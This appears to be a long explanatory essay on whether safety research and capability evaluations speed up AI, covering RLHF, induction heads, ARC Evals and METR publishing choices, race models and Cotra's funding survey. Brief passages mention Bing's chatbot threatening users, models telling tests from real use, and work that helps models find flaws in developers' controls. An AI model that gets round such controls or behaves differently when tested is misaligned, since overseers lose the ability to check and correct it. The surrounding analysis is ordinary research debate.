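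How much a contribution speeds up AI depends on how fast effective compute is already growing. Published estimates suggest that the compute used for the largest language models grows about fivefold a year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these give about 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute. If a treaty froze the supply of compute but not research, growth would fall to about threefold a year.

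| Yearly growth in effective compute | Value of a 10% gain | Value of a doubling | Value of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32 days | 8 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 15 days | 4 months | 12 months |
| 15-fold | 13 days | 3 months | 10 months |

The same training technique matters less in a fast-moving industry. This arithmetic is right, but the reassurance it offers depends on the speed that worries some people about AI.

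The 15-day speed-up also lasts only until someone else would have found the method, so it shrinks to a week if a competitor would have found it a week later. If the competitor would have taken six months, the speed-up is still at most 15 days, but the milestone people care about is more likely to fall within those six months.

Developers can keep some of the head start if they use the extra compute for research. If it made their research 3% faster for those six months (an illustrative figure), they would end the period about five days ahead and stay ahead after everyone else had the method. A permanent gain of this kind could matter more for AI several years away than the 15 days do.

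### Rare large ideas

Contributions can be very unequal even when the average is small. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 papers each speed up AI by an hour, and the remaining one speeds it up by 60 days. The average is about two and a half hours, but that one paper accounts for almost 60% of the total speedup. A researcher who looks at ten typical papers would conclude that the whole field is harmless.

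If researchers can recognise the rare paper that would speed up AI a lot, they should think hard about whether to publish it, and publish the rest. Otherwise, they should use the average effect across all papers, including the rare ones. The 2020 scaling-laws research is probably the best example of a major idea from safety-motivated people, but it was a deliberate attempt to improve language models, so it is weak evidence of how often safety research speeds up AI by accident.

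A better example of an accident may be the simple discovery that models do better when a prompt tells them to "think step by step". This looked like a minor way to get more careful answers, but the LessWrong essay *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* credits it with leading to reasoning models. In a long reply, one commenter accepts the example but treats it as an exception. Capabilities researchers had told the commenter that training on one kind of task usually doesn't help much with others.

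RLHF and induction heads are better tests of this argument, because people motivated by safety worked on both and others then used the results to improve AI.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He says most machine-learning researchers he talked to at the time thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as how to judge an AI's work when no human can check it. An early version with language models looked unpromising in 2017. Geoffrey Irving's team finished a successful version in 2019, and other people at OpenAI then developed the method for the company's products.

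In a footnote he later added to the 2023 essay, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done the most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

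Christiano's own low estimate works out to about one day for each year of work, more than 150 times the average of nine minutes. So even this estimate supports the objection that contributions are very unequal.

His main critic thought the effect was far larger. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, nearly two and a half years after GPT-3, and the critic thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between them. The critic also said that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up RLHF in the meantime. In fact, DeepMind had announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT came out, though Irving had moved there from OpenAI by then. The critic estimated that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF.

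Christiano disagreed about what had made ChatGPT popular. He thought it succeeded because it was easy to use, held a conversation and ran on a better underlying model than the original GPT-3. Many people were also seeing for the first time how good language models had become. He expected that OpenAI could have had very similar success with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good example conversations.

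People in the discussion tried to measure how much RLHF improves a model by comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which used supervised fine-tuning, with text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. One user who had tried both text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT found ChatGPT much better at dialogue. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the data or other parts of the training.

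The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users within days of its launch. Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic concluded that RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell. But another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Bing did. The critic's point is still a good one, because a test of average quality can miss the rare bad answers that embarrass a company.

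They also disagreed about how soon others would have developed RLHF. Christiano was sure that someone would have done so once it mattered commercially, and named John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, as an example. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety, so his team wasn't good evidence of what other people would have done.

The critic then argued that Christiano's contribution made no difference if others would have done the work anyway, and did harm by improving capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both conclusions, replying that doing the work earlier also gives safety researchers an earlier start on the next problem, and that any harm still has to be compared with the benefits. In *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, another critic accepts the need for that comparison but argues that RLHF sped up AI too much for the alignment it provided.

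The estimates run from a few days to about two months, and the evidence doesn't settle where in that range the truth lies. But Christiano is more convincing when he argues that RLHF or something like it was unlikely to stay undiscovered for many years, because companies had an obvious commercial reason to make their models follow instructions. Anthropic and DeepMind were both using RLHF before ChatGPT came out, but this only partly supports his argument, because both companies employed people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

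### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a sudden change early in the training of their language models. The models' loss briefly stopped falling smoothly. During the same period, induction heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. The team argued that induction heads might account for most of that ability.

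Nine months later, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues (2022) introduced the H3 design in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted an alternative to attention, which compares each word with all the words before it and so takes a great deal of computation on long texts. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, but they were worse at language.

To find out why, the team built a small artificial test based on the behaviour that Olsson and colleagues had described. A model had to notice a special marker and recall what had followed the same marker earlier. In a second test, it had to recall one item of a pair after seeing the other. Existing state-space models had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text, so the team designed H3 to do both.

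The results on ordinary text were good but not dramatic. The team measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. These are the scores for models of about 125 million parameters:

| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Older state-space design (GSS) | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

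By the 2020 scaling formula, going from 20.6 to 19.6 is equivalent to having about 1.4 times the compute. If compute grows tenfold a year, that would be worth around seven weeks, provided the gain carried over to the largest models. But most of the gain came from mixing attention with a state-space model of either kind. The step from 19.8 to 19.6, the part due to H3 itself, is equivalent to 7% more compute and would be worth about 11 days. This estimate leaves out speed. H3 models with some attention could also generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers, though much of that speedup came from better software for the chips.

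Olsson and colleagues deserve only part of the credit or blame for those 11 days. Researchers had used tests of paired recall since at least 2016, so Fu's team might have found the same weakness without the work on induction heads.

In 2023, Dao and Albert Gu used H3 as a starting point for Mamba, a better-known state-space model. AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba with attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them use these ideas. Judging by the public record, the discovery of induction heads gave engineers a useful test and perhaps sped up one line of research by days or weeks. There is no sign that it changed the course of AI as GPT-3 did.

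### Abilities that companies neglect

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a different objection, aimed at people who want to make AI better at safety research. They often say this would be fairly easy because companies have neglected the necessary skills, such as careful reasoning about questions that have no checkable answer. But when asked whether their work would speed up AI, they say companies have spent so much on capabilities that outsiders can add almost nothing. The essay argues that it is hard to believe both claims if the skills needed for safety research overlap with the capabilities companies have spent so much on.

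The long reply to the essay uses Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, to show how a skill can be neglected and easy to improve even when the general ability behind it is neither. A speaker of Ainu could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu but could do little to improve its debates in English, even though the two skills overlap heavily.

The analogy works better for knowledge specific to one subject than for a new training technique, which a company could copy and apply to something else. The reply concedes that techniques usually carry over to other uses and recommends making datasets and tests for philosophy instead.

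The same reply identifies a case in which the small-effects argument fails. Companies aren't trying to train models to get around developers' controls, so a safety researcher who made a model better at finding flaws in those controls could have a large effect. The argument therefore applies only to abilities that the industry is already working on.

### Small effects add up

If every safety researcher decides that nine minutes is too little to worry about, the field still brings AI forward by up to four days a year. The total can be larger if engineers at AI companies reason the same way, since almost every one of them is also a small part of the industry. Everyone could use this argument to excuse their own work, so it doesn't show that their combined work is harmless.

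However, the benefits of safety research add up in the same way as its harms. A typical safety paper makes AI only slightly safer, but nobody concludes from this that safety research is pointless. The ratio of benefit to harm is what matters, and it is the same for 600 average researchers as for one.

Suppose that each month of lost preparation raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Losing four days would then raise it by about 0.013 points, or one chance in 7,500. To justify its effect on speed, the whole field would need to reduce the risk by more than that each year, and the average technical researcher would need to reduce it by about one chance in 4.5 million. If a lost month instead raises the chance by a full percentage point, both reductions would need to be ten times as large.

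A field with any real success would easily meet these thresholds. The argument that researchers' contributions are small is useful only as an estimate of the harm, to be compared with the benefit. It doesn't excuse a researcher whose work has almost no chance of making AI safer, because the benefit may be even smaller than the harm.

### What automated research changes

All of these estimates assume that people do most of the research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models can direct experiments on eight unpublished tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

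Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same chip time and coding agent. They compared every model with the best human attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is like reaching in about 17 hours a result that took the expert 40. The model's attempts cost $282 each on average, while the human attempts cost $9,123.

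The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much compute they used, kept doubling about every 15 months.

A typical paper by a safety researcher would matter less if AI let companies search for better methods faster, because they should then rediscover the paper's method sooner. If a competitor would otherwise need six months to find it, and experiments are the only obstacle, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient would cut the wait to about 11 weeks. The paper would also matter less if effective compute grew faster, which it may. At 100-fold growth a year, a 10% gain in effective compute equals less than eight days of growth.

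But this probably applies more to combinations of known methods than to new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, along with about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. It found none with an important part that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the tasks may not have required new ideas. Still, these results provide no evidence that companies can use AI to rediscover an unusual idea quickly.

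Most of the better solutions combined published methods. That gives authors a new reason for caution, because an AI agent can read thousands of obscure papers and try whatever looks promising. A useful trick in the appendix of a safety paper might once have gone unnoticed for years. A company can now search for such tricks cheaply, so more of them will have some effect.

The tasks in TasteVal were also easier to score than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also gave the models the problems instead of asking them to choose problems worth solving.

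Another test suggests that models are weaker at that kind of judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same four areas later published. The agents were fairly good at finding the general directions researchers were pursuing but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Such judgement is hard to score because people disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' choices within 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and estimated that other human researchers would agree with those choices 77% of the time.

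Faster research would also leave less time to prepare. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. If it were right, people in December 2026 would have about two years left instead of three and a half, and each lost day would be almost twice as large a share of that time.

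## The argument for sharing what is known about AI capabilities

Researchers accused of speeding up AI usually reply that their effect is small, as Paul Christiano did about RLHF. In July 2023 he went further in defending research on the abilities of AI systems. He argued that people should publish what they learn even if this draws more investment into AI, because the world will handle AI much better if it knows what AI can do.

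Christiano wrote at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested leading models for dangerous abilities and was deciding how much to publish. The team was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he ran. Later that year it became an independent organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

ARC Evals mostly studied language-model agents, programs that let a language model pursue a goal over many steps, for example by writing plans, running code and browsing the web. A poorly built agent makes the model inside it look less capable than it is, so the team had to build good ones. Describing the results in detail would also teach readers something about building agents.

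When OpenAI released GPT-4, it described some of ARC Evals' tests. ARC Evals' *managing risks of our own work* reports that this description inspired Auto-GPT, an early agent, according to Auto-GPT's creator. The team thought a similar project would have appeared soon anyway, because LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, had developed independently before the team published anything.

### Why better knowledge might reduce risk

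Christiano wanted the team to share its test tasks, results and detailed impressions of what agents did well and badly. He would even have included small improvements in agent design that the team couldn't separate from the results.

Christiano's main reason for sharing information about capabilities was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company decides how carefully to guard a model against theft by estimating what a thief could do with it. Even a cautious company can fail if it wrongly believes that its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also react to abilities they can see. Christiano expected information about capabilities to be one of the main things that led them to act, unless there was a dramatic accident.

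He thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent". His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing ($S$ in the earlier inequality) were 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration ($h \, \Delta t$).

Christiano gave several reasons for expecting that sharing this knowledge would speed up AI only a little. The people pushing hardest for progress worked with these models every day, so a published test would teach them less than it taught outsiders. They were already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little. Progress had come mainly from scale and general efficiency, which didn't depend on knowing in detail what models could do. Other people also tended to find the useful tricks anyway. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several users had independently discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

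### A day now for half a day later

Christiano also thought that slower progress later would make up for some of the lost time. If companies invest in agents early, they use up the easy improvements, so later investment produces less progress. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he found anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

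A later day may also be worth more. Safety researchers will have more powerful systems to study, and governments will be paying more attention. Christiano guessed that an extra day once AI was very powerful would be worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. If $r$ is the share of the day that comes back and $v$ is the value of a later day compared with a present one, the net effect of speeding up by one day is

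$$-1 + rv$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, this is exactly zero. Across his range for $r$, it runs from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. Christiano therefore said he was ambivalent about faster investment and would discourage anyone from improving agents just to make AI safer.

The share $r$ can't be high for every kind of progress. Christiano pointed out that if all of them speed up by a day, powerful AI arrives a day sooner and nobody gets that time back. So the argument works only for neglected kinds of work. Work on agents was neglected in 2023 compared with work on larger models, which was receiving billions. Christiano had also heard the opposite theory, that early progress builds momentum, but he thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. GPT-3 fits this view poorly, because its success gave companies a reason to spend far more.

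The trade also gets worse as AI becomes more powerful. On Christiano's own view, days lost by speeding up AI in 2026 are worth more than days lost in 2023, and there is less time left to regain any of them.

### The separate argument about agents

Christiano's second reason was that faster progress in agents might be neutral or even good. The agents he had in mind break a task into steps that people can understand, and a language model carries out each step roughly as a person would. Overseers can read the steps and intervene. Better agents would also let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, which he thought was less likely to deceive them.

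Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, supported sharing information about capabilities but disagreed with this part of the argument. He expected developers to train agents directly on long, complicated tasks with reinforcement learning, and he considered such agents one of the hardest kinds of AI to align. Christiano replied that models were already doing better when they wrote out their reasoning and used tools, and that this advantage would grow. He guessed that training on whole tasks would make only a marginal difference, probably less than RLHF had.

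Habryka's forecast about training has proved more accurate than Christiano's. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Christiano was right that written reasoning would matter more, as OpenAI's o1 showed, but OpenAI trained o1 to reason using a method he had expected to add little.

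One commenter was much less sure than Christiano that better agents would be good for safety, but agreed that understanding capabilities was valuable and thought this was reason enough to share many results. Christiano agreed that either argument was enough on its own, and added that he should perhaps have put the one about understanding first.

Other commenters raised problems that apply to the first ground too:

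- A test might accidentally produce an agent far better than any that existed. One reader thought researchers should be ready to stop sharing if that happened.
- It matters whether someone else was about to build the same thing. Another reader thought it clearly good to copy a reckless public project in a controlled setting shortly before its release, but saw no obvious benefit in building a better version that nobody would otherwise have tried.
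- Companies might compete for the best score. The commenter who raised this suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models, so that governments could see what AI could do without anyone learning which company was ahead.

Another commenter argued that if safety researchers keep their expectations about AI capabilities to themselves while capabilities researchers talk freely, the secrecy mostly harms the safety side. Auto-GPT and similar agents, for example, had surprised many people in AI safety, although some of their colleagues had expected them.

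### What ARC Evals decided

The team didn't fully follow Christiano's advice. When it published its tests of agents built on GPT-4 and Claude at the start of August 2023, it left out the complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. For each task, it gave only the number of agents that succeeded, which made it harder to rank the models.

ARC Evals' best guess, like Christiano's but held with less confidence, was that fuller publication would have reduced risk and that most of the relevant people would have approved. But some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, and there had been little public debate, so it withheld some material. It offered that material to safety researchers on request, and planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers. The team had also set up an outside check on its work, partly because publishing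 its full methods "could make it easier to develop capabilities that cause harm", according to ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*.

ARC Evals had a milder policy than MIRI's secrecy by default. ARC Evals published unless it saw a particular danger, and it gave its reasons for each kind of omission.

### What formal models of races imply

Christiano's critics worried that companies would race harder if they knew more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study a simple game-theoretic version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus $s$. The team with the highest score wins. Its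 AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

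| What the teams know | High enmity, capability matters a lot ($e = 1$, $\mu = 2$) | Lower enmity, capability matters little ($e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about capabilities, including their own. When enmity is high, it is safer for teams to know only their own capability than to know everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind drops precautions until the rival no longer gains by dropping its own. If the two are almost level, the leader takes almost no precautions. The second column shows an exception, where it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

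Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought it unrealistic that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a weaker team sometimes gets there first. In their model of two competing states, state $i$ has a score $k_i$, again its capability minus its safety level, and wins with probability

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

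Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number $m$ is the race's decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory. Suppose two states are tied, and one cuts its safety level by 0.1 to gain a lead of 0.1.

| Decisiveness $m$ | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 6 | 65% |
| 50 | 99% |

If both states started at complete safety, the cut in precautions adds a 10% chance that winning ends in disaster. At $m = 1$, it raises a state's chance of winning by only two percentage points, so a sensible state keeps its precautions even when it can see that its rival is level with it. At $m = 50$, the same cut makes victory almost certain, which gives the rival a strong reason to cut its own precautions too.

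Secrecy carries a different danger, because a state that knows it is weak but can't see how strong its rival is may cut corners in the hope of catching up. If it could see that it was hopelessly behind, it would have less reason to. Openness therefore makes rivals less likely to cut corners when they are far apart and more likely to when they are close, though the second effect is strong only if small leads are decisive. In the paper's main worked example, which assumes high enmity, secrecy is riskier when $m$ is below 6 and openness is riskier when it is above 6.

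They illustrate both dangers with examples from the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without showing them. The US Air Force privately estimated that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, the first satellite, was a public demonstration by the Soviet Union when it was only slightly ahead, and it set off the space race. These examples make the mechanisms easier to picture, but they don't test the model, because the authors chose them to illustrate it.

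Decisiveness in AI may have risen since Christiano wrote. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when people are confident about how effort turns into progress, and scaling laws give companies some of that confidence. It would fall again if the next advances depended on ideas nobody has had yet. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness helps at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warn against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

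Neither model includes governments that might regulate the race or investors who might fund it, so both leave out the main benefit Christiano expected and much of the harm. They also concern what rivals learn about each other, but when METR tests an AI model that is already on sale, competitors learn little because they can buy access and test it themselves.

The models are more relevant to proposals to make companies disclose what their unreleased systems can do. In a debate about one such proposal, its supporter had once feared that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expected rivals to race as hard as they could anyway. Another participant replied that disclosure would also show rivals which research directions worked and help them raise money.

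### Cotra's survey

In the summer of 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, was planning to fund researchers to measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but she thought its benefits would outweigh that harm. It would convince people that such AI might be near, if it was, and make it possible to require stronger precautions once models reached certain abilities.

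She worried about the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of a risky act to happen when many people could do it alone and only the most optimistic one needs to go ahead. Suppose a project is harmful, and ten funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

even though nine out of ten careful people would be expected to reject it. A funder can guard against this by asking what the others think and following the majority.

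Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits and a longer description of the projects she had in mind, and asked whether funding them would be good or bad overall, ignoring other uses of the money.

| Considered answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
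| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| Did not reply | 17 |

Support was less enthusiastic than it appears from these totals. When asked for their first instinct, only 16 of the 30 who replied liked the idea, and 11 felt torn or found it complicated. But most had thought about the subject for themselves, with 25 people rating themselves 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 (almost entirely deferring to others) to 5 (a well-developed view of their own).

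Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have supported it. Open Philanthropy went ahead and published two requests for proposals.

The choice of the 47 people matters more. Cotra selected them herself and tried to include academics, company employees, policy specialists and people from MIRI's circle. One critic said an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, the survey wasn't anonymous, and her request began "I want to launch". Someone hoping for a grant might have been reluctant to call her project harmful.

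Such pressure would have had to be very strong to hide a majority against the plan, since even a tie would have required at least 12 of the 25 supporters to be secretly opposed. A shared mistake is more likely. The respondents worked in the same small field and had read the same summary by Cotra, so their judgements were less independent than those of the ten funders in the example. A vote among them is a good check on one person's unusual optimism but a weak check on an error shared by the whole field.

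Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano and said that ARC Evals would not be eligible for the money, which dealt with the financial conflict. His views may still have influenced hers, since she made much the same case a few weeks after his essay.

Nate Soares of MIRI felt torn about the funding and had no idea whether it would do good. He accepted that people would need to see what AI could do, but feared that the tests would miss the real problems and falsely reassure people. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test found dangerous abilities. He expected people either to carry on into disaster or to realise that they were in deep trouble and slow down a great deal. He would have preferred the effort to go directly into hard limits on AI capabilities, with tests to check that developers obeyed them.

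Habryka leaned in favor of this kind of work, depending on how much it cost. He thought it would be bad to pay for a $5 million run that trained leading language models on a large variety of games, because that would build better agents instead of measuring existing ones. He thought smaller runs that adapted existing models for less than about $1 million were probably good. This rule is practical because a funder can check a budget more easily than predict how a result will be used.

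### How people have used METR's measurements

METR has since produced the best-known measurement of AI capabilities, the time horizon, which it introduced in March 2025. We can use it to check some of what Christiano and his critics expected. METR pays experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to predict an agent's chance of success from the time the experts needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however long the AI itself takes.

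Horizons have grown exponentially. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At those rates, annual growth rose from about 3.3-fold to 6.5-fold.

Forecasters quickly adopted METR's time-horizon measure. Greenblatt had considered an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 a serious possibility, and used METR's figures to conclude that progress had been faster than before, but not by that much. A METR researcher has also published a model of when AI might do nearly all AI research, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

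Extrapolation can mislead, however. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap fits METR's (2026) own warning that companies train heavily on tasks a computer can grade, so tests made of such tasks tend to overestimate real-world performance.

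AI companies use METR's work for safety, as Christiano hoped. METR says that in 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research. But companies also compete over scores, as the commenter expected. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Star, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. A company could raise its score without building a generally better model. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR has published descriptions of many of its tasks, and that a developer could train on similar ones, such as cybersecurity contests.

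An employee of one AI company said in an online discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks. The employee said the companies had their own reasons to want AI that could do long tasks and AI research, unrelated to METR's time-horizon chart. A METR researcher similarly argued that if companies were guided mainly by the chart, they would be asking METR how to improve their agents, and leaked plans would contain time-horizon targets. This is a sensible test, though outsiders see few of the companies' plans.

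Christiano's argument is weakest on investors. He expected published results to inform outsiders more than AI developers, and they did, but those outsiders included investors. *measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who had designed one of METR's tasks, quotes the venture capital firm Sequoia. In January 2026, Sequoia told readers that if they bet on one exponential trend, it should be the growing ability of agents to do long tasks. It projected from METR's trend that agents could reliably do a year of expert work by 2034.

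The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies came to treat it as a schedule and invested to keep up, which helped make it come true. The author suspects that METR's chart has the same effect and is now less proud of having contributed. A commenter replied that the chart can't have influenced any model released before March 2025, when the trend was already clear. That shows the chart didn't start the trend, but it could still have sped it up afterwards. The METR researcher thought companies would find a time horizon much harder to plan towards than a new generation of chips.

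Nobody has measured how much money the chart brought in, but the arithmetic of the last section gives a sense of scale. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the chart led investors to pay for 1% more of it, AI would arrive

$$365 \times \frac{\ln 1.01}{\ln 15} \approx 1.3 \text{ days}$$

sooner. If each lost month raises the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, as in the earlier example, this adds about one chance in 23,000. A chart that improved even one important decision by a government could easily be worth that.

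**Policymakers** were supposed to provide most of the benefit, but the evidence for that is the thinnest. The essay names informed governments as the best argument against its own view, and cites an advocacy group that used evidence of this kind to call for safeguards. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest figure. Both are examples of advice to governments, and neither shows that a government changed a law or a budget because of METR's results. The chart may well have influenced officials who never cited it, but no government decision on record is comparable to Sequoia's use of it.

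METR has also published results that give investors less reason for excitement. In a 2025 trial, programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower, though METR later estimated a real gain of about 20%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Christiano had wanted to share both the abilities and the limits of AI systems, and findings like these could restrain investment as well as encourage it.

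METR chose not to publish a leaderboard or colour its chart by company, and it keeps many tasks private. Its researcher said it could also publish less often or seek less publicity, but neither seemed appealing for now. METR still publishes each named model's horizon, so anyone can work out the ranking. The 2023 suggestion to publish only the best result across all models would have preserved the trend that governments need while making it harder for companies to compete over scores.

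## What singular learning theory measures and how it could help safety or capabilities

Singular learning theory (SLT) studies which of many possible solutions a network settles on during training and when it moves from one to another, whereas METR tests what a finished model can do. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over about 20 years, and Wang and Murfet's experiments on induction heads grew out of it. Whether SLT could do more for safety or for capabilities depends on what it measures and how well those measurements work in large models.

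### Complexity as room to move

A neural network's parameters can change without changing its predictions. In many networks, for example, an engineer can double the weights going into a neuron and halve the weights coming out without affecting the output. Statisticians call such models singular, and classical statistics usually assumes that models are not like this. Because so many parameter settings produce the same predictions, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complex a network's solution is.

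SLT uses the learning coefficient instead, written $\lambda$. Start from a solution at a low point of the loss, and consider all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Leaving out a slowly changing factor, the volume of these settings shrinks as a power of $\epsilon$:

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Then $\lambda$ is 1, and making the tolerance ten times smaller leaves a tenth of the volume. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is much flatter near its minimum, $\lambda$ is only 1/4, and the same change leaves more than half the volume. If a model has $d$ parameters and they all affect the loss as in the first example, $\lambda = d/2$. Each parameter the model doesn't use subtracts 1/2 from $\lambda$.

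A low coefficient therefore means that the parameters can change a lot without making the solution worse, and SLT treats such a solution as simple. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined a version of the coefficient for a single solution, which lets researchers compare different points in the same training run.

### When a better-fitting solution takes over

Watanabe's theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner. This learner never picks a single parameter setting. It gives every setting a probability and updates all the probabilities as data arrive. The free energy $F$ of a group of similar settings is the negative logarithm of the group's probability, apart from a constant that is the same for every group, so the learner favours the group with the lowest free energy. After $n$ samples, the leading terms are

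$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

Here $L$ is the loss per sample of the best setting in the group. The term $nL$ penalises poor predictions and grows in proportion to the number of samples. The term $\lambda \ln n$ penalises complexity and comes from the shrinking volume. After $n$ samples, the learner has largely ruled out settings whose loss is more than about $1/n$ above the best. The remaining volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda \ln n$.

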